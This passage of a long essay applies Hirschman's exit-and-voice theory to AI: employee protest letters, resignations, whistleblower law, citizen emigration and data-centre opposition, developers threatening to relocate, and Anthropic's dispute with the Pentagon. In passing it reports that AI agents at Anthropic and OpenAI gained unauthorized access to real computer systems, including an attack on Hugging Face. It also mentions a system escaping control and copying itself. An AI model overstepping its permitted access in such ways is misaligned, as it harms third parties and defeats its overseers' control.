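On the first day 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, even though senior managers at the largest companies had signed by name. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse. Others may have doubted that their managers' support would last. An assessor could usefully ask about their reasons, because doubts about managers would mean that staff expect to be punished for speaking up even when the company agrees with them.

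A company can also endorse a principle while resisting the rules that would bind it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. The government hadn't agreed to much either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

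### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act as responsibly.

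Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Researchers who had resigned with similar warnings before him received much less attention, and the next person to do so may too. The timing helped Coxon, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently admitted that their models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

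Two Anthropic employees who kept their jobs then supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Without Coxon's resignation, they might not have said these things to so large an audience. His exit prompted others to use voice, an effect that is missed if leaving and complaining are treated only as alternatives.

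Anthropic let both men speak, which suggests that speaking up carried little risk for them, at least on that subject. The company's own leaders had described similar dangers. Repeating a warning that the chief executive has already given tests an employer's tolerance less than revealing a broken promise does.

OpenAI's staff had more reason to be nervous. In January 2026 the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, soon after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. It accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. In October it fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's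 commitment to safety*, 2026).

Outsiders and most colleagues can't settle disputes over why someone was fired without seeing the evidence. But a firing can silence other employees whatever the reason for it. An employee who thinks there's even a one in five chance that a colleague was fired for speaking up has to consider that risk before she speaks up herself. An assessor should therefore ask staff why they think the person was fired, as well as trying to establish the actual reason.

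David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left around this time. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

### What the companies did next

Several companies became more cautious in the second half of 2026, but the order of events makes it difficult to credit their employees. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said that the break-in had forced it to. Nolan reported that staff concern was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated such incidents. That may be right, but a company whose software has just attacked another business has enough reason to pause and investigate even if its staff raise no concerns.

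The pause was also limited. On August 28, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI started training a model much more powerful than its best public one. In the days after Coxon's resignation, chief executives of frontier developers called for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, credited them with adding to a surge of public attention that Coxon's post began. The executives gave up nothing by making these calls unless they acted on them.

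On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

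Pressure from staff could explain the decision. Anthropic employees had supplied nearly half of the first day's signatures, and the company had the most to lose if people who had joined for its caution lost faith in it. But Amodei had signed the same letter, so he may have wanted the delay for the same reasons as his staff. Politicians were also pressing for restraint, and Anthropic had raised a vast sum from its listing eleven days earlier, which made a short delay easier to afford. The sequence of dates isn't strong evidence of employee power, but internal records showing that managers had opposed a delay until staff demanded it would be.

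### Whether to stay

In 1970, Hirschman considered why people stay in organizations they believe are doing great harm. He was thinking of officials who disagreed with President Johnson's policy in Vietnam but didn't resign in protest. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former member of the administration, he described how the White House tamed its doubters by making them official dissenters. They could state their objections at meetings, which eased their consciences, but everyone came to expect the objections and learned to discount them. By agreeing to stay on the team, the dissenters gave up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign.

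Hirschman also thought that if an organization can cause a catastrophe, it may be useful to have worried people inside when the crisis comes, even if they stayed partly out of timidity. But he expected the world to suffer from too much of this timidity, because the worse a policy becomes, the more easily an official can persuade himself that he is needed in his post.

Hubinger and Marks might be official dissenters in this sense, speaking openly while Anthropic carries on. Or they may be influencing decisions that outsiders never see. It would help to know whether their objections have ever stopped or changed a project, and whether they have told anyone what would make them leave.

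Some AI safety researchers argue that even at a developer that was in a hurry and paid little attention to the danger, ten worried people among a thousand researchers could collect evidence of risk, monitor how the company used its own models and add safeguards. They might get 1% of the computing power, in proportion to their numbers. Their safeguards would have to be so undemanding that managers found it easier to allow them than to get rid of ten people. Critics with experience of such companies reply that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder. They also doubt that a rushed developer would give its safety staff a proportionate share of computing power or let them publish alarming results.

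The argument about replacement is harder to apply than it looks, because it depends on how replaceable an employee is, how much influence she has, and whether her work makes the technology more powerful or safer. Suppose that an engineer's replacement would be 95% as productive as she is. If she resigns, the developer loses only a twentieth of her output, along with whatever caution she brought to meetings. That favors staying if her caution affects decisions. If she has little influence, almost nothing is lost when she resigns, and the publicity might make it worthwhile. A researcher whom the company can't replace would slow the developer down by leaving, but if she works on safety, her departure would slow the work that reduces the risk.

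Those who favor quitting add that former employees can speak more freely and that outsiders tend to trust them more. Several former employees have founded research organizations. Outsiders can also easily verify a resignation, but they can't check an employee's claim to be quietly influencing the company. People who spend every day with colleagues who think the work is acceptable may come to agree with them for bad reasons.

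### Refusing the work

An employee can also keep her job and openly refuse to help make models more capable. This is voice with some of the force of exit, because the developer loses part of her labor while she stays to explain her refusal. Supporters think this puts managers in an awkward position, because firing her for a moral objection would alarm her colleagues and giving in might lead others to refuse too.

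Managers can also respond to a refusal by moving the employee to a harmless job and waiting for a mistake that would justify firing her. She would then have lost her influence, and would find it hard to say she was fired for refusing. It is also hard to define which work to refuse, since a tool for monitoring a model may make the model easier to sell and so help pay for a more powerful one. Someone who declines a specific task and gives a reason is in a stronger position than someone who stops work altogether, because the company can fairly say it fired the second person for not doing her job. One OpenAI researcher says he refused capabilities work from his first day and kept his job, but he had an unusually relaxed manager and already had a reputation in the field.

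Political scientists have studied a similar choice among people whose cooperation keeps a government in power. In *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, Pinckney and Trilling (2025) took a random sample of periods in which democracy was being eroded. They recorded the actions of resistance campaigns and of four kinds of institution that governments rely on, called pillars of support. Noncooperation, in which people in those institutions refuse to do what the government needs from them, succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 33% for verbal protest. Verbal and physical protest made up 57% of the 293 tactics in the data, despite their poor record.

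Campaigners outside the institutions did best when they relied mainly on quiet diplomacy and personal relationships. In those cases, the institution shifted toward defending democracy about 39% of the time. Such a shift was less likely when campaigners mainly applied pressure than if there had been no campaign.

The study shows a correlation, but officials choose when to refuse and may wait until a government is already weak. Suppose that refusal and verbal protest have the same success rate, 80% in easy cases and 20% in hard ones. If 78% of refusals but only 22% of verbal protests happened in easy cases, refusal would succeed 67% of the time overall and protest 33%. The difference in cases could therefore explain the whole gap, though nothing indicates that it does.

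There are other reasons to doubt that the result applies to a company. A government can't easily replace its judges or its army, but a developer can lawfully fire people who won't do their jobs and hire others. Success in the study meant protecting democratic institutions that already existed, whereas staff at an AI developer would usually be asking for something new. AI employees do face similar risks to most officials in the study, who risked their careers and friendships rather than prison, though the employees could also lose their shares. The findings are a reason to take refusal seriously, but an assessor shouldn't use 67% as the chance that it would work at OpenAI.

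### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that these laws were of little use to them, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel for them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because almost nobody can prove retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues observe of the January firing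 at OpenAI.

The protection is narrow, however. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may not qualify. It protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, so it does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper and would not have covered Coxon's posts on X.

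A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley welcomed the backing of 22 groups and argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging people from coming forward.

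The bill had not left its first committee by June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve it. As of mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, according to St. George (2026) in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. For now, employees outside California depend mostly on general laws. One of these, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, has protected Anthropic employees since the company's listing if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include misleading statements to investors about safety.

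Legal protection reduces the risk of speaking up but doesn't make anyone listen. A whistleblower can win back pay two years after the developer has released the model she warned about. An assessor judging whether a law helps should look for reports that led to a change before the harm occurred, and at how long the change took.

### When AI does the work

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In September OpenAI said it had met its own goal of building an "automated research intern". *Pacing the Frontier* warned that developers might be close to automating AI research. If so, its signatories may soon lose much of their bargaining power.

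How much a developer loses when employees resign depends partly on whether engineers or computing power limit its progress, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. Suppose a developer has 1,000 engineers, each of whom can do five times as much with AI's help, and 100 of them resign. If engineers are the limit, the developer loses a tenth of its output, which is five times as much work as those 100 people could have done without AI. In that case, automation has made each employee more valuable. If computing power is the limit, the remaining 900 may be able to keep all the machines busy, and the developer would then lose almost nothing. The enormous sums that developers have committed to computing suggest that it is often scarcer than engineers, though developers may still depend on a few people who decide how to use it.

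Staff power might therefore pass to a smaller group. Twenty indispensable researchers could organize more easily than 700 employees, but the developer could choose them for their loyalty and pay them enough to keep it. A mass threat to resign, like the one in November 2023, would be much weaker against a company that could run for six months with a tenth of its staff. Fewer people would also see what went on inside, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

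An assessor can look for signs of this change without access to a developer's internal systems, by checking whether the next model comes out late when a team leaves, and whether the company still offers large sums to keep people and for which jobs. If departures stop causing delays and most salaries stop rising while the developer keeps growing, L has probably fallen for all but a few employees. Employees who want lasting protections, such as a written right to criticize the company or an outside body to hear their complaints, would do better to bargain for them before L falls.

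## Citizens: emigration, protest and a state's need of its people

An engineer who resigns from an AI developer can often find other work in the same city, but a citizen who objects to what her state does with AI has to find another country that will admit her and leave behind her relatives, her career and most of her political influence. For most people that is worse than putting up with the policy, so they can't credibly threaten to leave. Yet governments have sometimes changed course because people were leaving, and sometimes because people who meant to stay protested.

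### Emigration as a safety valve

In 1778 the French economist Turgot hoped that European rulers would have to be "just and enlightened" now that the oppressed could emigrate to America. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman observed that Turgot was treating the state like a firm that improves because its customers are leaving.

The mass emigration of the nineteenth century mostly had a different effect. The ships to America carried many "actual or potential anarchists and socialists, reformers and revolutionaries", and their governments were glad to see them go. Hirschman cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. But many of the countries that lost people also extended the right to vote in this period. Hirschman suggested that the two were connected, because rulers could more safely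 share power once many of the discontented had left. This was a conjecture, and he had looked for historians who had considered it but found none.

Emigration worries a government when the country cannot spare the people. In the late 1950s about 15 in every thousand Irish residents were leaving each year, mostly for Britain. Politicians stopped calling emigration a safety valve and began to say the country was bleeding to death. In 1958 they accepted, without opposition, a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. The plan's success is uncertain, since emigration may have fallen in the 1960s partly because Britain had fewer jobs to offer. East Germany was under much the same pressure as its citizens left for West Germany, but its government responded by building the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep them in.

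Hirschman thought emigration threatened small states most, because a large country can easily absorb a loss of people that would seriously harm a small one. The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, are among the world's most populous countries. About five million Americans would have to leave every year to match the Irish emigration rate. Ordinary citizens who move abroad over AI policy are therefore unlikely to influence either government, though a few hundred departing AI researchers might.

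### East Germany in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans who could travel to Hungary a way to the West for the first time since 1961. Thousands left this way that summer. Protests at home then grew, contrary to the idea that exit weakens voice. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig went from hundreds of people to about 70,000 on October 9, and a month later the government opened the Berlin Wall.

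In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) acknowledged that emigration and protest had together brought down the East German regime. People had previously experienced the two mainly as alternatives. He particularly credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the demonstrations up close and pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's original model.

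Clark and colleagues attribute the change to the open border, which they argue made the citizens' threat to leave credible, so a government that had depended on them all along could no longer ignore them. The sociologist Steven Pfaff emphasized what the people who remain learn from departures. People in a dictatorship hide their opinions, and a mass flight shows each of them how many others are unhappy. He developed this idea into a theory of collective action in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). *We want out/We're staying put*, a 2021 essay on Hirschman's account, adds that people take more risks when they know they could escape if things went wrong.

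The slogans suggest that bargaining doesn't fully explain the protests. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out", but others chanted "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman meant, among other things, "you won't get rid of us". According to the 2021 essay, the same dissenters often chanted both. That may overstate the overlap, because a Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that would-be emigrants and reformers had gone separate ways at a Leipzig demonstration. People who announce that they are staying aren't threatening to leave, so the signal that Pfaff described probably gave them more courage than any bargaining power did. But the government could not tell how many of them would change their minds.

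In a 2003 study of East German districts, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found that protest was greater where a moderate number of people had left than where few had, but weaker where very many had, because emigration also breaks up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organize. Suppose a town has 20 organizers, each able to bring 30 people onto the street. If five emigrate and the news emboldens everyone else, so that each remaining organizer can bring 60, the crowd grows from 600 to 900. If 12 emigrate and the remaining eight bring 60 each, it shrinks to 480.

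Who decides which people may leave also matters. East Germany had long issued some exit visas, and *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* examined more than 500 randomly chosen applications. Officials were significantly more likely to approve those from people active in the opposition. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* studied a reform that forced the country to issue more visas and found that the resulting emigration reduced participation in the 1989 revolution. This effect was partly offset because each departure made other people want to leave too. East Germany thus got rid of critics through a slow, supervised procedure, but a sudden flight it couldn't control later overwhelmed it.

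Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Colin Barry, Chad Clay and colleagues argued in *Freedom of foreign movement, economic opportunities abroad, and protest in non-democratic regimes* (2014) that letting people leave reduces unrest under such regimes, but only in some circumstances. East Germany was also unusual because its citizens could move to a richer, freer state where people spoke their language and the government treated them as its own citizens. People who dislike their government's use of AI have no such neighbor. The Soviet Union's decision not to send troops mattered as well. When a state loses people over its AI policy, it is useful to find out whether officials chose who left, whether the people who remained knew why the others had left, and whether enough organizers stayed.

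### Harms that nobody can leave

Hirschman thought that states could keep their citizens by offering public goods such as peace, equality and respect for human rights. He imagined each country specializing in something it did especially well, and people accepting lower incomes at home in return. A state could try this with AI by strictly limiting police use of face recognition, for example, which would give people who hate surveillance a reason to stay or to move there.

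Emigration protects people only from harms that stop at a border. If terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen, the epidemic would reach countries that had banned the model. A system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself onto computers anywhere. These are public evils, which reach even people who were never customers. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still be harmed if attackers use AI to carry out a cyberattack on her hospital.

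Emigrating may leave a citizen worse off. Suppose her state's AI policy causes her a loss of 1, of which 0.3 comes from surveillance at home and 0.7 from the risk of a global accident. By leaving, she can recover at most 0.3. If moving itself causes a loss of 0.4, she ends up worse off by at least 0.1, and she gives up her vote in one of the few countries whose laws could reduce the larger risk. For harms like this, the number of people who emigrate is almost useless for estimating how many object.

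Voice can occasionally create an exit. One of Hirschman's notes describes how, after an 1880 law in Cuba placed obligations on slave owners, enslaved people won their freedom by joining with abolitionists to bring charges against owners who broke it. The historian Rebecca Scott called this "voice in pursuit of exit". On a far smaller scale, citizens can demand the right to have a person instead of a model decide their claim for benefits. Voice cannot create an exit from a danger such as an engineered epidemic, because no law can let one person opt out of it.

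Most of the world's people live in states without frontier AI. They share the risks that cross borders, but they cannot vote in the United States or China and have no relationship with either state to end. Their own governments may speak for them, if those governments have any influence.

### Why a state listens to people who stay

A citizen who cannot emigrate may still be able to withhold something that her government needs, such as taxes, labor or military service. Clark and colleagues work this out for taxes. A government has been taxing a citizen's investments at a low rate and then raises it. She can pay, object or stop investing. If she stops, the government collects the higher tax once, since it takes her a while to move her money, and nothing after that. If it gives way, it collects the lower tax indefinitely. Giving way is at least as good for the government when

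δ ≥ 1 − τ<sub>L</sub>/τ<sub>H</sub>

where τ<sub>L</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are the low and high tax rates, and δ is what a dollar of next year's revenue is worth to the government today. With rates of 20% and 50%, δ has to be at least 0.6. A government that expects to lose power within months may value next year's revenue at much less than that, and will take what it can.

A government that gives way to these citizens today may not need them in ten years, and they may stop investing now if they expect to lose their influence. Clark and colleagues argue that rulers set up parliaments and other limits on their own power partly to reassure such people. In seventeenth-century England, the crown needed money from merchants and wool producers who could hide their wealth, so it had to take account of a larger part of society.

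Revenue from oil or copper removes this reason to bargain. A government can sell oil without its citizens' approval, so it doesn't need to offer them limits on its power in exchange for taxes. It can also keep taxes low and spend generously, which gives people less reason to demand a say. Some researchers instead emphasize that the money pays for rewards for supporters and a stronger police force. Political scientists call the result the political resource curse.

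In Clark and colleagues' account, the share of revenue that comes from resources matters more than the amount. Suppose two governments each earn $90 billion a year from oil. One also collects $10 billion in taxes, and the other $810 billion. If each loses a tenth of its tax revenue, the first government's total income falls by 1% and the second's by 9%. The second therefore has much more to fear from its taxpayers, although both earn the same amount from oil.

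### Whether AI could free a state from its people

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could weaken citizens by making institutions less dependent on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states serve people partly because people control them directly, through votes and purchases, and partly because they can't function without people. AI threatens their dependence on people first. A company replaces some workers because its competitors do, and a ministry replaces some officials because software is cheaper. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave institutions with less to lose by ignoring human interests.

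On this argument, direct control then weakens too. Companies that earn their money from AI can spend it on lobbying, and AI systems may come to produce much of the news and culture that shape how people vote. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the others. Humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans it.

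Drago and Laine (2025) explicitly compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace more senior people. Income would move from workers to the owners of AI systems and the computers that run them, and governments would come to live on taxes from those owners. Neither companies nor governments would then have much financial reason to pay for ordinary people's education or health. This would happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Drago and Laine recommend preventing AI catastrophes by technical means so that governments have less excuse to centralize control, spreading AI widely so that ordinary people stay economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before they are needed.

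Neither work measures how far this has gone, but public accounts give some idea. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes and about 11% from corporate income tax, so it clearly still depended on its people. The 84% overstates its dependence on their work, however, because individual income tax includes tax on investment gains. A falling share of revenue from wages over several years would be a better warning sign than any count of jobs that AI could do.

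### Objections to the comparison

Clark and colleagues name Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries that have plenty of oil and remain democracies, and explain that all four had well-established democratic institutions before the money arrived. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, argues that the order of events is central. Rulers already limited by institutions go on using the revenue for citizens' general benefit, but where such limits are missing, the revenue removes any reason to create them. Urging reform on a government that already depends on oil revenue therefore does little good, and he concludes that outsiders should try to make rulers less reliant on the resource.

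If AI revenue works like oil revenue, established democracies have much less to fear than dictatorships do. But oil revenue replaced only taxes, and Norway's government still needed Norwegians to teach, police the streets and count votes. AI might eventually replace much of that work too, so Norway's success is only partly reassuring.

A related objection is that votes and courts bind governments whether or not those governments need anybody's money. Retired people, for example, do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians seek their support because they vote.

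A vote counts only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. On October 9, 1989, armed police and troops were waiting for the marchers in Leipzig, and they did not open fire. If the government had commanded machines that followed orders, it would not have needed the consent of police and troops. Kulveit and colleagues are most persuasive on this point. It suggests that anyone judging a state should consider whether an unlawful order would still depend on people who could refuse it, as well as employment figures. Automating a small part of its security forces could free a government from this constraint far more than automating most of its tax office.

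The third objection is that governments can tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. Data centers are easy to find and hard to move once built, which makes their owners easier to tax. Voters who still control their government could use the revenue to make everyone richer. But the government would then depend on the owners for its income, and by the logic of the resource curse it would listen to them before voters.

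Clark and colleagues describe a similar effect of foreign aid, which makes a government depend less on its citizens and more on its donors. Donors can use this influence to get political reforms if they want them and are willing to withdraw the money. Even then, the reforms tend to be superficial, and they stop or are reversed when the aid ends. Citizens whose welfare depended on the goodwill of a few AI companies would be in much the same position as citizens of a state that depends on aid.

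The comparison with oil is therefore weak evidence that established democracies will stop listening to their citizens, but it is a good reason for citizens to secure legal limits on government power while their governments still need them. The comparison applies more strongly to a state that has few such limits and expects to use AI in its police and army.

### What citizens had changed by December 2026

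In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These answers show what people think when asked, but not whether those opinions would change their vote. A politician has little to fear from a voter who worries about AI but votes on the cost of living. In September, St. George reported that AI regulation had stalled in Congress while the House voted on data-center costs. One would expect this if representatives fear anger about electricity bills more than anger about AI risk. A legislator who lost a seat over AI, or who changed a vote after hearing from constituents, would be better evidence of influence.

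Citizens and the officials they elect have also gone to court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

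Unlike most forms of voice, a lawsuit can lead a court to compel a company that would lose nothing by ignoring the people who sue. The nonprofits are asking for the most and perhaps have the hardest case, because they would have to persuade a judge to use California's laws against unfair business practices to halt the main work of five companies over harm that has mostly not happened yet. The attorneys general allege injuries to particular people, a kind of claim courts routinely hear.

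In early December, all these suits were too recent to judge by their results. A settlement that only costs money would be weak evidence that lawsuits restrain developers, since a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can treat it as an expense. A change in how ChatGPT treats children would be stronger evidence, unless OpenAI had planned it anyway. The company says it has already built "industry-leading" protections for younger users.

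Opponents of data centers have achieved more. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, it counted 20 projects blocked or delayed, worth $98 billion. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, found at least 25 projects canceled after local opposition during 2025, about four times as many as the year before.

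Residents have an advantage in local planning decisions that they lack almost everywhere else in AI policy. A developer needs the local council's permission to build on a particular piece of land, and the council answers to a few thousand voters who would live next to the building. A few hundred angry people can fill the meeting room. They can put pressure on the council without threatening to move away, and they have a strong personal reason to turn up, so the collective action problem is mild.

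The totals still exaggerate what the opponents achieved. The dollar values come from developers' announcements, which are often optimistic. A delay may last only a few months, and some canceled projects would have failed anyway for lack of electricity or money. A company that one county turns away can also try the next. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, in the Arizona desert, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer decided to build outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. In December state regulators approved the project's electricity supply. The protesters had not stopped the data center, but they had probably saved a lot of water.

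That was a real gain, and close to what many of them had asked for. Residents who object to noise, water use or electricity bills can win concessions like these because the harm is local and the council can refuse a permit. People who worry mainly about how a developer tests its models gain less, since the company can train the same model in another state. Opponents would slow AI development only if they blocked so many sites that developers ran short of computing power. Judging whether that has happened requires counting the projects that went ahead as well as those that were canceled.

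## Governments and developers that break with each other

A company that can build its data center in the next county has some power over a council that wants its taxes, and companies can have the same kind of power over national governments. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that a government that needs revenue may let the people it taxes influence its policies so that they pay more willingly. People who can move their assets more easily may get better terms.

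Suppose two industries each pay $10 billion a year in tax, and the government considers raising both rates by a tenth. One industry can't move, so it would pay $11 billion. The other would shift a fifth of its business abroad and pay only $8.8 billion. The government therefore raises only the first industry's rate, although both industries were worth the same to it.

Clark and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why owners of capital usually have more influence over governments than workers do. They also give it as one reason the US government rescued banks more readily than carmakers in 2008. That example is weaker because a failing bank, unlike most failing carmakers, can bring down others within days.

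Sweden's Wallenberg family shows that owners can have influence without threatening to leave. In the late 1990s the family reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market, and its motto means "To be, not to be seen". Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs as an example of how powerful people may never need to raise their voices. But they describe no threat to leave, and the family would have struggled to move so much of the country's industry abroad. Sweden's need for its companies may be enough to explain the family's influence. Hogfeldt (2005), in *The History and Politics of Corporate Ownership in Sweden*, noted that ownership of European companies remained stable through the twentieth century's wars and political turmoil, which suggests that many owners did well by staying.

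### What a developer could take with it

A model's trained parameters, or weights, are the easiest part of a developer to move. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could send abroad in under half an hour, though the government can forbid the transfer. Researchers can move too, but they need visas, and many would rather not uproot their families. A company can change its legal home with some paperwork, but it would still have to obey American law when it sold to Americans.

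Data centers can't move. Reason's *Capital Flight* (1989) compared the immovable factories of an earlier age to an oil field, which governments could tap through taxes and regulation. A data center's owner could in principle ship its chips to another country, but the most advanced chips are subject to US export controls. A developer that left would still owe what it had promised to pay for computing power.

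A developer has the most power over a government before it builds. It can make governments compete for its next data center, but it can't credibly threaten to move one it has already built. A threat to open its next research office elsewhere is also much more believable than a threat to move the whole company.

### Threats to leave over regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Two days after his threat, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Three weeks later the European Parliament voted for rules on models like OpenAI's. The EU softened these rules before adopting the final act in 2024, but kept obligations for the models' developers. Pressure from France, Germany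 and Italy, which wanted softer rules partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, is a likelier explanation for the changes than Altman's brief threat.

Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would not release its next models for handling images in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. A month earlier, Ireland's data-protection regulator had asked it to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The regulator let the training go ahead in May 2025, after Meta had improved its notices and made it easier for people to object. Both sides had compromised, so it is hard to say how much withholding the models affected the outcome.

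In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, answered that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. OpenAI could not have escaped the bill by moving to Texas, so its threat to leave was credible only if it was willing to give up its Californian customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Much of the industry and several members of Congress had also lobbied him against it. He may also have worried about start-ups that had not yet chosen a location.

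In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's reorganization, though OpenAI denied having such plans. The next month the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he wouldn't oppose the reorganization, in return for commitments that included safety measures and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. His request for that promise suggests that he valued the company's presence, as Bates and Lien would expect. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether he would have demanded more of a company that couldn't leave.

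When a developer threatens to relocate to escape a rule, the move would be enough only if the rule applies to companies based in that place. If it applies to companies that sell there, the developer would also have to stop selling there.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In the best-documented break so far, the government was the customer. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, and neither side disputed most of its account.

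That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic removed most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

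Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude, said he had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

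The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract for classified work, which set off the boycott of ChatGPT, followed within hours. In *Our agreement with The Department of War*, OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

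Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3. The following morning, the official negotiating with Amodei still wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two courts

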